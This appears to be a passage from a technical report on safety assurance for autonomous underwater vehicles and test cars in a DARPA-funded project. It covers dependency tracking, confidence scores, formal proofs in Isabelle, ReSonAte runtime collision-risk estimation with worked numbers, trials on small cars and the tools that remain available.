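1. The software correctly estimates the remaining battery charge.
2. It correctly calculates a safe route home.
3. The controller reacts correctly when the charge becomes critical, in every foreseeable mode of operation.
4. These functions work together correctly.

The fourth part is the kind of claim the simplified pipeline argument lacked. For each part, CAID can trace a chain from the requirement through the system function, software model, component, test case and test result to the claim. If a programmer changes the battery estimator, CAID follows the chain forward and shows which tests and claims the change may affect. It can also follow the chain backward from a claim to show everything the claim depends on.

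CAID still mainly flags items affected by a change rather than updating them automatically. Meijer and colleagues' slides show the dependencies after a change and then "cleaned", apparently once someone has dealt with the affected items. Leaving this step to a person seems right, since software can tell that a test result is old but not whether a small change to the code matters. The slides list the complexity of the relations and simultaneous updates as open challenges. Vanderbilt University's *CAID tool framework available* describes the software as an open-source prototype.

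Automation is also partial elsewhere. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), the GSN argument updates automatically when properties or results change in PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a system model. Engineers still link updates from the framework's other verification tool by hand.

### Putting a number on confidence

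A reader of a 100-block argument may want to know how much confidence to place in it. In 2019 Hartsell and colleagues named Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory as possible ways to calculate that confidence, but left both for future work.

A Bayesian network treats each claim as something that is true with some probability. Suppose the safe-heading claim has a probability of 0.9 and the mitigated-hazards claim 0.8, independently. An expert then estimates how likely the vehicle is to be safe in each case, say 0.99 if both claims are true, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. The probability for the top claim is

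0.72 × 0.99 + 0.26 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.84.

If the expert changes the 0.5 to 0.2, the answer drops to 0.77. No test of the vehicle determines which number is right. A claim with ten subclaims would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such estimates unless the expert simplifies the table.

Dempster–Shafer theory separates doubt from ignorance. Evidence can give a claim a belief of 0.6 and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted, without counting it against the claim. Two independent pieces of supporting evidence with beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂ combine as

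*b* = 1 − (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂).

If simulated missions support a claim with a belief of 0.6 and a reachability analysis supports it with 0.5, the combined belief is 0.8. The combination rule requires independent evidence, so it would overstate the support from two test results that came from the same simulator.

Ramakrishna and colleagues used a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory to score the evidence for the car's components. An expert scored attributes of the lidar such as its measuring range, the programming language and the developers' experience. Readings within three metres got 0.8 and those beyond six metres got 0.5, while C++ got 0.8 and Python got 0.5. The expert also chose each attribute's weight by intuition. The combined scores were then passed up the argument, with a claim taking the lowest score among subclaims joined by AND and the highest among those joined by OR.

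These rules can overstate confidence. If ten independent subclaims each have a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 0.35, but the AND rule returns 0.9. The OR rule is a bigger problem in the braking example, which has one branch for a stationary car in front and another for a moving one. The car has to be safe in both situations, yet the paper joins the branches with OR. If the stationary case scored 0.8 and the moving case 0.4, the whole argument would score 0.8.

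NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway made a broader criticism in 2017. They reviewed the proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that proponents usually supported them with one illustrative example that gave a plausible answer, not with controlled experiments or historical studies. They showed that the techniques can also give implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to field a critical system.

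One defence of confidence scores follows Rushby (2015), who had already proposed in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* to weigh the evidence at the bottom of the tree, where probabilities make some sense, and judge the reasoning above it by logic. Under that approach, a missing claim about depth control is an error to fix, whatever the scores elsewhere. A more modest defence is that scores help engineers find the weakest branch, even if the total means little. Ramakrishna and colleagues conceded that a confidence score is probably not enough to judge a safety case.

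The critics' case is stronger when the decision is whether to launch a vehicle. A team can check a predicted collision rate against a thousand simulated missions, but it has no similar way to check a confidence score of 0.84. Hartsell's dissertation moved toward estimating risk, with estimates for each hazard that change during operation and prompt a re-evaluation of the assurance argument. The 2025 framework still tracks a confidence score for every goal.

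### Proofs inside the argument

*Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) puts the proofs, the requirements and the argument in one document. Its assurance case concerns another underwater vehicle, a portable craft of less than 200 kg that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. The case focuses on the vehicle's Last Response Engine, a safety controller between the operator and the autopilot. The controller limits the vehicle to 1 metre a second in normal operation and 0.1 metres a second near obstacles, and switches to collision avoidance when it calculates that the course is unsafe. It contains no neural network and is the kind of separately designed safety controller that Hartsell and colleagues wanted alongside a learned one.

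Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A claim in the document can refer to a theorem by name, and Isabelle reports an error if the theorem does not exist or lacks a proof. When an engineer changes a distance in the model, Isabelle rechecks everything that depends on it. A failed proof therefore shows up in the argument immediately, a check that the Vanderbilt toolchain's links did not provide.

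Foster and colleagues proved that the controller never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state in which it can do nothing. The proof handles the sensor readings symbolically, so it covers infinitely many values.

Isabelle also checks physical units, and rejects a formula that adds a distance to a speed. This would not by itself catch a mix-up of radians and degrees, a possible error in the toolchain's diagrams, because angles have no dimension in the SI system. The paper's typeset formula for the time until the vehicle is closest to an obstacle adds a squared distance to a squared speed. Isabelle would have rejected this, so the mistake is probably only in the typeset copy. The paper's numerical example does not reveal it because the obstacle is due north, so the faulty term is zero.

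The links between requirements and the model are weaker than the proofs. One requirement allows the controller to enter normal operation when the vehicle's speed is less than 0.1 metres a second, but the model's condition also allows exactly 0.1. The difference is harmless here, but the argument still includes the claim that the model implements the requirement. Isabelle checks only that the linked part of the model exists, so a person has to check that it matches the English requirement.

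The published argument, which Foster and colleagues mark as unfinished, allocates three of the ten listed requirements to parts of the model. The collision-avoidance manoeuvre was still under development, so the model does not specify what the vehicle does once it detects a collision course. They also assume that the vehicle can supply the position and speed of each obstacle. On the Vanderbilt vehicle, a neural network that reads sonar images does much of that work, and the evidence for the network comes mostly from tests. Foster's approach would suit the Vanderbilt vehicle's safety controller and mission logic, but the claim about the sonar network would still need statistical evidence.

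*ACCESS* (2024) extends this work with software that manages and evaluates an underwater vehicle's assurance case during design, then evaluates it again using data from operation.

### A defence vehicle in 2025

*The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes an assurance case for an engineering demonstrator in the defence sector. The developers had designed the vehicle from system models, so the safety team based the assurance case on the same models, much as the Vanderbilt group had. For the autonomous functions, the safety team used SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), a method from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that combines argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence.

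The main difficulty was the lack of precedent. King and Nair knew of both model-based safety assurance and SACE but struggled to find evidence that anyone had used them on real projects, particularly in defence. They had to plan and define much of the implementation themselves. A tool that generates a tree of claims would have saved them some drawing, but they would still have had to work out which claims a regulator accepts for a large uncrewed vehicle and how much evidence each one needs.

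## Estimating risk during a mission

The assurance case for a pipeline vehicle describes the vehicle as it was at launch. If a thruster weakens during the inspection, the vehicle becomes more likely to hit a rock, but the assurance case stays the same. *ReSonAte* (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems), by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues in 2021, presented a way to recalculate the probability of a collision while the vehicle runs. Engineers draw a hazard diagram at design time, and during the mission the software updates the diagram's numbers from sensor readings, fault reports and assurance monitors.

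### The bow-tie diagram

The diagram is a bow-tie, a format that safety engineers first developed for the oil and gas industry, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram*. A hazardous event sits in the middle, with the threats that can cause it on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right stop it from ending in harm.

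The team drew one diagram for the simulated BlueROV2 and one for a car in the CARLA driving simulator, and did most of its testing in CARLA.

| Part of the diagram | BlueROV2 | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A stationary obstacle closer than 30 m | A pedestrian crossing, or a vehicle ahead |
| Barrier before the event | Obstacle avoidance (inferred) | The neural network that drives the car |
| Hazardous event | The obstacle is closer than 5 m | The car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed |
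| Barrier after the event | Emergency surfacing (inferred) | Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar |
| Consequence | Collision | Collision |

The paper describes the underwater threat, event and consequence but does not name the barriers. The two listed in the table are the vehicle functions that would naturally serve as barriers.

Each event also has a severity class with a maximum acceptable rate. In the car's diagram, a vehicle ahead has no severity, an unsafe approach is minor and a collision is catastrophic. Hartsell and colleagues define risk as likelihood times severity, but the software updates only the likelihood.

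### From a threat to the chance of a collision

The calculation depends on a state *s* with three parts: the faults present in the vehicle, the environmental conditions and the current monitor outputs. For each threat *T*, a function gives its expected rate *R*(*T* | *s*), in occurrences per minute. For each barrier *B*, another function gives the probability *P*(*B* | *s*) that it holds. The rate of the hazardous event adds up every threat that gets past its barriers:

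*R*(event | *s*) = Σ *R*(*T* | *s*) × Π (1 − *P*(*B* | *s*)).

The barriers on the right then reduce this rate further:

*R*(collision | *s*) = *R*(event | *s*) × Π (1 − *P*(*B* | *s*)).

If λ is the resulting collision rate, the chance of at least one collision within a time *t* is

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

This last step assumes that collisions arrive at random at a steady rate. In the driving tests, *t* was one minute.

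The next table gives a worked example for the BlueROV2 with one threat and two barriers. All the numbers are illustrative. The vehicle meets an obstacle every two minutes, a rate of 0.5 per minute.

| Vehicle state | Avoidance holds | Surfacing holds | Collisions per minute | Chance in 1 minute | Chance in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 1.0% | 26% |
| One weak thruster | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 5.8% | 83% |
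| After thrust reallocation | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.019 | 1.9% | 43% |

In the healthy row, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 gives 0.01 collisions per minute. With a weak thruster, each barrier's probability of holding drops by 0.2. This triples one barrier's failure probability and doubles the other's, so the collision rate is six times higher. Even at the healthy rate, the chance of at least one collision during a half-hour inspection is about 26 percent, assuming the rate stays constant.

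When the software does not know the state exactly, it averages over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The printed formula does this separately for each side of the bow-tie, which gives the wrong answer when one condition weakens barriers on both sides. Suppose there is one barrier on each side, each fails 10 percent of the time in still water and 50 percent in a strong current, and the two conditions are equally likely. Averaging each barrier first gives a collision chance of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent per obstacle. The correct figure is 13 percent, the average of 1 and 25 percent. The error disappears when the state is known, and Hartsell and colleagues assume that the vehicle always knows its environmental conditions. That is a strong assumption under water, where the vehicle would need a sensor to measure the current.

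### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities came mostly from simulation. To measure how well the neural network handles a vehicle ahead, the team generated 300 driving scenes in which that threat occurred exactly once and no pedestrian appeared. Weather and camera faults were free to vary. If *n* scenes had a given condition and the hazardous event occurred in *k* of them, the estimate is

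*P* = 1 − (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 0.75 for two failures in ten scenes and 0.92 for no failures, so a short run of successes never produces a perfect score.

The team estimated the effect of each condition separately and then multiplied the effects together. This saves a great deal of data. Six detectors, for blur and blockage on three cameras, have 64 possible combinations of readings, but estimating them one at a time takes only 12 numbers. A seventh variable is the output *m* of the network's assurance monitor, which grows as the images become less like the training data. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, give the complete formula. Leaving out a constant for sensor failures, it is

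*P* = (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−0.049(*m* − 5.754)))) × Π (*p*ᵢ/0.4),

where *p*ᵢ is the success rate for the current reading of detector *i*. The 0.4 appears to be the network's overall success rate, which means that it failed to keep a safe speed in more than half of the calibration scenes. With the monitor at zero and no camera alarms, the formula gives 0.72. A blurred right camera lowers that to 0.44. A monitor output of 20, the later paper's threshold for an unfamiliar scene, lowers it to 0.42 even when the cameras are clear.

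The result still depends partly on expert judgement. Engineers chose the diagram, the conditions that might matter and the S-shaped curve for the monitor. They also used the same function for pedestrians and vehicles, after observing that the network handled both about equally well.

They also sorted the weather into bands, which makes the risk estimate jump at the boundaries. The emergency brakes' chance of success is 0.714 when rain is between 40 and 60 percent of the simulator's maximum, and 0.042 between 60 and 80 percent. A car's estimated collision rate would therefore more than triple as rain rose from 59 to 61 percent. Laplace's rule gives 0.042 if the brakes failed in all 22 of 22 scenes, although larger samples could round to the same number. A smooth curve through the same data would avoid the jump, and so would more scenes near the boundary.

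For the BlueROV2, the team used 350 simulated runs in which thruster 1 failed at random to between 0 and 60 percent of its normal efficiency. The obstacles were cubes 0.5 to 10 metres wide that appeared 5 to 30 metres from the vehicle, so all of them were within the 30-metre threat distance as soon as they appeared. An obstacle that appears at six metres leaves the vehicle one metre to react before the hazardous event occurs, whereas a rock on the seabed usually comes into sonar range gradually. The resulting probabilities are probably too pessimistic for a vehicle whose sonar works well, and more accurate for one that detects rocks late.

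### How well the estimates matched the collisions

The main test used 608 simulated drives of about a minute each, with varying cloud, rain, brightness, camera blur and camera blockage. The team also ran six scenes 20 times each, in increasingly bad conditions, and compared the average risk estimate with the number of collisions.

| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per run |
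|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates rise with the danger, and every gap in the table is small enough to be chance, since an average of about 0.5 collisions over 20 runs can easily be off by 0.16. The 608 drives give a clearer picture of the errors. A straight line fitted to all of them, after grouping, is

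observed = 0.520 × estimated + 0.283.

An estimate of 3 collisions per minute corresponds to about 1.8 actual collisions per minute. Hartsell and colleagues note this overestimation at rates above 1 per minute. Double counting may explain it, because a blurred image can trigger both the blur detector and the assurance monitor, and the formula then lowers the network's chance of success twice for one cause. Such overlaps are most common in the worst scenes.

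The error at the low end is more worrying for safety. The line fitted only to estimates of 1 or less is 0.848 × estimated + 0.159, so an estimate of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.24 observed collisions. A vehicle that decides whether to continue by comparing the estimate with a low threshold would be relying on estimates that are too low. The line is least certain near its ends, so the size of this error is unclear.

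The team compared ReSonAte with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all the drives. The log likelihood, which measures how well each set of predictions fits the outcomes, was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the fixed rate. The difference of 30.9 is far too large to be luck, but over 608 drives it means that ReSonAte gave each outcome only about 5 percent more probability on average. The comparison favours the fixed rate, because nobody would know the true average in advance. However, a few of the 46 weather scenes in the driving study had also supplied data for the barrier probabilities, so the test was probably not fully independent.

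The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds. The monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds and raised graphics memory use from 47 to 87 percent, on a desktop computer with four high-end graphics cards. Any reduction in computing load for a small submersible would have to come from the monitors.

The published underwater evidence is a single run. At 45 seconds, thruster 1 fell to 60 percent efficiency and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle rebalanced its thrusters, the estimate dropped to 0.15. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the paper reports no count of underwater collisions to compare them with, and in 2021 Hartsell and colleagues were still checking the estimates over larger sets of runs. Their list of conditions varied in the 350 runs does not include thrust reallocation, so it is unclear which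 data support the 0.15 estimate.

Even the lower figure is high. If it is the collision risk over one minute, as in the driving tests, the chance of a collision over ten minutes at that level would be 80 percent. Either the run took place among unusually many obstacles or the estimate was far too pessimistic.

### Barriers that fail for the same reason

The formula multiplies the failure probabilities of the barriers, which is correct only if they fail independently. The software accounts for some of the dependence. For example, if a weak thruster makes both avoidance and surfacing less reliable, the software raises both failure probabilities because the state includes the thruster's condition. The formula does not account for shared causes that the state leaves out.

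Suppose, again with invented numbers, that avoidance fails for 10 obstacles in 100. In five cases the vehicle turns too late, and in the other five the sonar never detects the obstacle. Surfacing fails one time in five when the sonar works, so the formula predicts two collisions. But the software can't order the vehicle to surface for an obstacle the sonar has not detected, so all five undetected obstacles cause collisions. One of the five late turns also ends in a collision, which makes six in total, three times the prediction.

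The size of this error depends on how the team measures the second barrier. If the data come from missions in which avoidance failed, they include undetected rocks, which lower the measured success rate. If engineers instead test surfacing on its own, by placing obstacles at five metres with a working sonar, they will miss the shared failure. Some of the 350 underwater runs were close to this second design.

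### Rare collisions and missing hazards

The test car collided about once every 72 seconds, which made the probabilities easy to measure, but a vehicle fit for service would fail far less often. If a barrier held in all 350 runs, Laplace's rule would still estimate its chance of failure at 1 in 352. With one obstacle every two minutes, that estimate implies an 8 percent chance of the hazardous event per hour, even if the barrier is perfect. This minimum estimate depends on the number of simulations, and it is higher for conditions that only a few runs covered. Two such barriers in a row would give a collision chance of 8 in a million per obstacle. That figure assumes the barriers fail independently, and 350 runs are too few to confirm it.

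Hartsell and colleagues proposed steering the simulations toward rare, dangerous conditions, and Ramakrishna and colleagues tried this on the car in 2022. Their two search methods used the results of earlier scenes to choose the next one. Of the 250 scenes each method chose, 83 and 92 percent counted as high-risk, compared with 66 percent for random search. The better method took 897 minutes, compared with 323 for random search.

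Few of the high-risk scenes contained actual violations, such as running a red light. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to the car's network and emergency brakes, which were good enough to cope. However, the score that guided the search included ReSonAte's own estimate, so the search tends to find scenes that are already dangerous according to the bow-tie. It can detect other dangers only when they cause a violation.

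Test conditions can quickly diverge from the data used to estimate the probabilities. The threshold for high risk was set so that only 5 percent of the calibration scenes would exceed it. Scenes generated by random search exceeded it 66 percent of the time, so they must have been much harsher. The software still estimates risk in such conditions, but without a margin of error. Confidence bounds were listed as future work in 2021.

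The underwater diagram contains only stationary obstacles, so a drifting net, another vessel or a tangled tether would not change the risk estimate. The paper also does not list currents, silt or sonar noise among the underwater conditions that were varied. An assurance monitor can help when silt makes the sonar images unusual, but only if engineers have connected its output to a barrier and measured the effect. Bow-ties describe simple chains of events. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams cannot represent complex interactions, such as a vehicle swerving around one rock into the path of another, but consider them sufficient for many common hazards.

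### What the estimate adds, and whether the vehicle acted on it

A fixed assurance case uses an estimate made before launch to argue that the risk remaining after all safety measures is acceptable. ReSonAte can replace that estimate with a current one. If the limit in the illustrative example were 0.02 collisions per minute, the claim would hold for the healthy vehicle, fail when the thruster weakened, and narrowly hold again after reallocation. The operator would see which claim had failed and when. Engineers still have to choose the limit, and the current estimate does not change the rest of the argument, including the claim that they have found every hazard.

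The software described in *ACCESS* keeps a model of an underwater vehicle's sensors up to date during the mission and re-evaluates the evidence that the sensors are free of random hardware faults. It checks an individual piece of evidence, whereas ReSonAte calculates the combined effect of faults and conditions on one hazard.

Ramakrishna's *Designing Safe Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* sketches a design in which the risk estimate goes to a program that re-evaluates the assurance case. A decision manager then acts on the result, for instance by switching controllers. The BlueROV2 run did not include these steps. The estimate appeared as a message on the vehicle's network, and the thruster diagnosis, not the risk estimate, triggered the reallocation. Hartsell and colleagues mention surfacing as a possible response to excessive risk but leave using the estimate for such decisions to future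 work.

Sigdel's *Tools for Assured Autonomy* describes a student project that connected ReSonAte to the toolchain through a plug-in. The plug-in calculates collision risk from the recording of a finished simulation, so it is useful for comparing designs but can't protect the vehicle during the run. It was meant for scenarios with moving obstacles, which the published diagram does not cover.

A later Vanderbilt dissertation, *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, does select a control action to reduce the estimated risk. Its demonstrations use a small remote-controlled car and the CARLA simulator. Timing would be critical in any underwater version. In one of the 2021 driving scenes, the collision came 11 seconds after a sudden increase in image brightness. The software also smooths its estimates by averaging the last 20, which delays any warning.

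## Use outside the simulator and after the project ended

All of the project's published underwater results, including the risk estimates for the BlueROV2, come from simulation. There is no public account of the team's software steering a vehicle in water, though Northrop Grumman may have run tests that it never published.

### No published test in water

The most likely case of use outside the simulator is a demonstration from the program's first phase. In January 2020, DARPA reported that the underwater vehicle had completed its test mission using significantly less time and energy, and had done in one mission what would typically take several. DARPA gave no figures and did not specify whether the vehicle was real or simulated.

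DARPA was clearer about the other two groups. Boeing's partners ran a live exercise with a small aircraft, which steered around an obstacle it detected while taxiing and stopped when something obscured its camera. HRL Laboratories, a research company, drove a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle, around obstacles in what DARPA called a physical demonstration. The difference in wording suggests that the underwater test took place in a simulator, but DARPA does not confirm this.

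In the project's slides, Karsai and colleagues present a safety proof for the "NGC UUV", presumably Northrop Grumman's vehicle, but the proof covers only one control step of a mathematical model of it. Vanderbilt University lists a small mobile robot as the project's demonstrator. The robot has sonars and lidars, moves much like an underwater vehicle and can follow a pipeline. Ordinary lidar has a very short range in water, so the robot probably ran on land in place of an underwater vehicle. The university gives no test results for it.

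In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics and colleagues left the move from the simulator to a real BlueROV2 for further research. They planned to run the onboard software on the Kinetic release of ROS and Ubuntu 16.04. Standard support for both ended in April 2021, about five months before the paper appeared. The last release of the original ROS lost support in 2025, so anyone attempting the move now would probably start by rewriting the code for its successor, ROS 2.

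The University of Pennsylvania group, the other university team on the underwater problem, also worked in simulation. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) uses the program's pipeline mission as a case study, and its "real" system is a detailed simulator. The researchers proved properties of a simplified model and built monitors to check whether the proof's assumptions hold during a mission. Their model includes a heading sensor that lags during turns:

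estimated heading = true heading + *d* × commanded turn,

where *d* lies between −0.1 and 1.5. For a commanded turn of 4 degrees, the error could be anything from −0.4 to +6 degrees. Only a trial in water can establish whether a real vehicle's heading estimate stays within that range.

### Trials by other groups

Other researchers have since put learned controllers on a real BlueROV2. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) describes one such trial in the harbour of Pointe Rouge in Marseille. The obstacles existed only in a 3D model of the scene, so a mistake could not damage the vehicle. An acoustic system located the vehicle to within a metre, and a cable connected it to a control station on the surface.

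The same approach would suit Vanderbilt's thruster-fault experiment. Engineers could imitate a fault by scaling down one thruster's command after the diagnosis network has recorded the original value, then measure how far the vehicle strays from its track. In simulation, rebalancing the thrusters cut the average cross-track error by more than three metres, which a positioning system with sub-metre accuracy could detect.

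Suitable hardware designs are also available. *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* (2026) describes an add-on module with a Jetson computer and a stereo camera that fits an existing BlueROV2 without modifying it. The module runs ROS 2 and can steer the vehicle without an outside computer. The researchers published the design files, parts list and assembly instructions.

Vanderbilt's software would not run on this platform unchanged. The platform uses the BlueROV2 Heavy, which has eight thrusters instead of six, so the diagnosis network would need new training data and 17 inputs instead of 13. The onboard computer sends the autopilot a total force and torque, which the autopilot apparently divides among the thrusters, so thrust reallocation would have to move into the autopilot. The module also has no sonar, which the Vanderbilt vehicle needs to find the pipe.

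### Tests on small cars

The project did test some of its methods on hardware, mainly on DeepNNCar, a low-cost remote-controlled car that drove indoors. The experiments addressed a weakness of the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted fallback takes over from the learned controller. A sudden switch between two controllers can make the vehicle's behaviour inconsistent. The team blended their commands instead. In its simplest form, the blend is

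steering = *w* × learned command + (1 − *w*) × safe command.

If the network steers 10 degrees left, the safe controller steers 20 degrees left and *w* is 0.8, the car steers 12 degrees left.

Vanderbilt University summarises two studies of this method by Ramakrishna and colleagues. In the 2019 study, a simple blend had 40 percent fewer safety violations than the network alone, and a blend whose weights depended on the driving situation had 60 percent fewer. In the 2020 study, a blend with weights chosen by reinforcement learning left the track 60 percent less often than the network alone. The blended controllers also drove faster, at about 0.4 metres a second.

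The percentages are hard to interpret without the number of violations. Suppose the network left the track 10 times and the blend four times over the same distance. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the blend would occur about 9 percent of the time. With 100 and 40 violations, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The tests show that blending can work with a real camera and real motors, but they are weak evidence that it would work in a pipeline inspection. Leaving an indoor track is a mild failure, and a car can stop, whereas a submersible drifts with the current. Blending can also be dangerous near an obstacle. If the network steers left around a rock and the safe controller steers right, the average of the two commands may send the vehicle straight into it. A proof that the safe controller avoids the rock would not apply to the blended command.

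The 2019 car could also pass heavy computations to nearby computers. An underwater vehicle without a cable has no comparable option, because radio signals fade within a short distance in water and acoustic links carry little data.

Johnson's group tested its run-time reachability check on a different car, a one-tenth-scale F1/10. According to Karsai and colleagues, the car's camera network caused collisions at 1 metre a second, but there were none with the check, which hands control to a fallback at 0.7 metres a second. The group ran 20 trials with each of two learned controllers on a Jetson TX2, and the check added an average of 7 to 20 milliseconds. The TX2 is one of the computers that Stojcsics and colleagues proposed for the BlueROV2, so this timing result is more useful for the underwater vehicle than the driving results. It is unclear from the slides whether the car drove on a physical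 track.

### What is still available

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a program summary, describes two release routes for the program's tools. The existing route was CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems. The other, a Defense Department platform run by its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was still planned. The department merged that center into a new office in 2022.

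The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists about 25 tools from the program, including the ALC toolchain, listed as ALC Design Studio. The verification tool NNV and ReSonAte have separate entries, so an engineer can use either without adopting the whole toolchain.

| Tool | Access | Most recent sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
| ALC Design Studio | In a browser, after creating an account and logging in | Launch page online in June 2026 |
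| BlueROV2 software | Simulation package in the team's public release | Project website online in August 2026 |
| NNV | Public code repository; runs in MATLAB, which is commercial software | Paper on version 3 in 2026 |
| ReSonAte | Tools portal | No maintenance date given |
| CAID | Open-source prototype | Karsai's 2024 talk |

The Assured Autonomy launch page is still online, but the studio may not start. The studio depends on the team's servers for simulation and training, so a user could log in and still be unable to run anything. CPS-VO's archived page, *ALC Design Studio*, gives a contact address for the team and links to the documentation.

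The toolchain's maintenance date is not public, but the newest paper in its website's publication list is from September 2021. The standalone BlueROV2 package is probably the safer choice for working with the underwater example because it can run without the team's servers. Vanderbilt University describes it as a complete, fault-tolerant software system for an autonomous underwater vehicle. It extends UUV Simulator and other simulation packages, so it also depends on those packages staying usable.

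In a May 2022 synopsis, DARPA still expected design products for commercial and defence use to incorporate the program's tools. Development of NNV has continued, but there is no public sign that any commercial product includes the ALC toolchain.

### Use by other people

Most of the documented users outside the core team were students who worked with its members. In *Evaluation of ALC Toolchain on Neural Network models and Architectures*, Wang tested whether the toolchain could model an autonomous car. Wang built a system that had a learned steering controller and another that used OpenCV, a library for conventional image processing, and blended the two controllers with fixed weights. The version with learned weights, which Ramakrishna and colleagues had tested on DeepNNCar, was not yet in the toolchain.

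Wang also trained a network to distinguish vehicles from other objects, using 7,325 images, and it reached 96.67 percent accuracy on test images. Wang did this work on Google Colab, an online programming service, and listed its drawbacks as poor reproducibility and traceability. Wang concluded that the toolchain solved both problems and could save a lot of time, but that training and testing within it needed improvement. This feedback is useful, but Wang's mentor was Ramakrishna, one of the toolchain's developers, and Wang gave no measurement of the time saved.

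The project's safety argument has been reused more widely than its software. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* reused the BlueROV2 assurance case and two patterns behind it. One pattern argues that engineers have reduced each risk to as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The other comes from ReSonAte. The tests of language models combined the two patterns and needed only the argument, not the toolchain or the simulated vehicle.

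In *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai describes traditional safety arguments as extensively documented but often informal, which makes them hard to apply to learned components. The project aimed to formalise these arguments so that software could re-evaluate them. In his 2022 keynote, Karsai listed the modelling of assurance arguments among the toolchain's results, but not their re-evaluation during operation, which was part of the original vision.

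### Adding a mission to an existing vehicle

After 2022, the group appears to have developed individual tools more than the toolchain as a whole. In his 2024 talk, Karsai explained the need for one of them, the dependency tracker CAID, using the example of an underwater vehicle that must take on a new type of mission, pipeline inspection.

The vehicle must descend close to the seafloor, find the pipe and inspect as much of it as the battery allows. It must also watch for a failing battery or control surface and return home safely in every scenario. The engineers add a side-scan sonar, connect it to the software and update the mission logic. They then have to devise new tests and revise the safety argument. The table lists some of these changes with the effects an engineer might expect on a vehicle like the BlueROV2.

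| Change | Possible effect | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the sonar | More drag, weight and power use | The motion model, proofs that use it, and the battery and return calculations |
| Add software to process sonar images | Less spare computing time | Whether monitors and obstacle checks still meet their deadlines |
| Change the mission logic | A new task competes with an emergency response | The order of priorities in the behaviour tree |
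| Travel near the seafloor | More rocks and less room to turn | The hazard model and avoidance tests |

A change to the vehicle can affect software that nobody has edited. Suppose a vehicle travels at 1.5 metres a second and draws 120 watts from a 240 watt-hour battery. It can run for two hours, so it must turn back within 5.4 kilometres. If the new sonar draws another 10 watts, the battery lasts only about 1 hour and 51 minutes, and a vehicle that still turns back at 5.4 kilometres would lose power about 800 metres from home.

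A test of the battery software alone would pass, because its code hasn't changed. CAID can flag the return calculation only if someone has recorded that it depends on the sonar's power use. The tool follows recorded dependencies reliably, but engineers have to find any that are missing.

CAID runs inside Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, with extensions for editing system models and safety arguments. Other programs monitor the source code, models and arguments for changes, and a database stores the links between them. This setup suits programmers' existing workflow better than a separate web environment, and it lets the team track ordinary software as well as neural networks.

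Open-source components make the problem harder because other people change them on their own schedule. A Linux update, for example, could alter the timing of every program on the vehicle. If CAID marked every safety claim as affected after each update, engineers would soon have too many warnings to review properly, but if it tracked too few dependencies, it would miss real problems.

Learning during service would add to this work. Karsai's 2022 slides include a mode in which components learn "overnight" from operational data. A sonar network that retrained after each day's inspection would need new test results, and probably a recalibrated monitor, before the vehicle went out the next morning.
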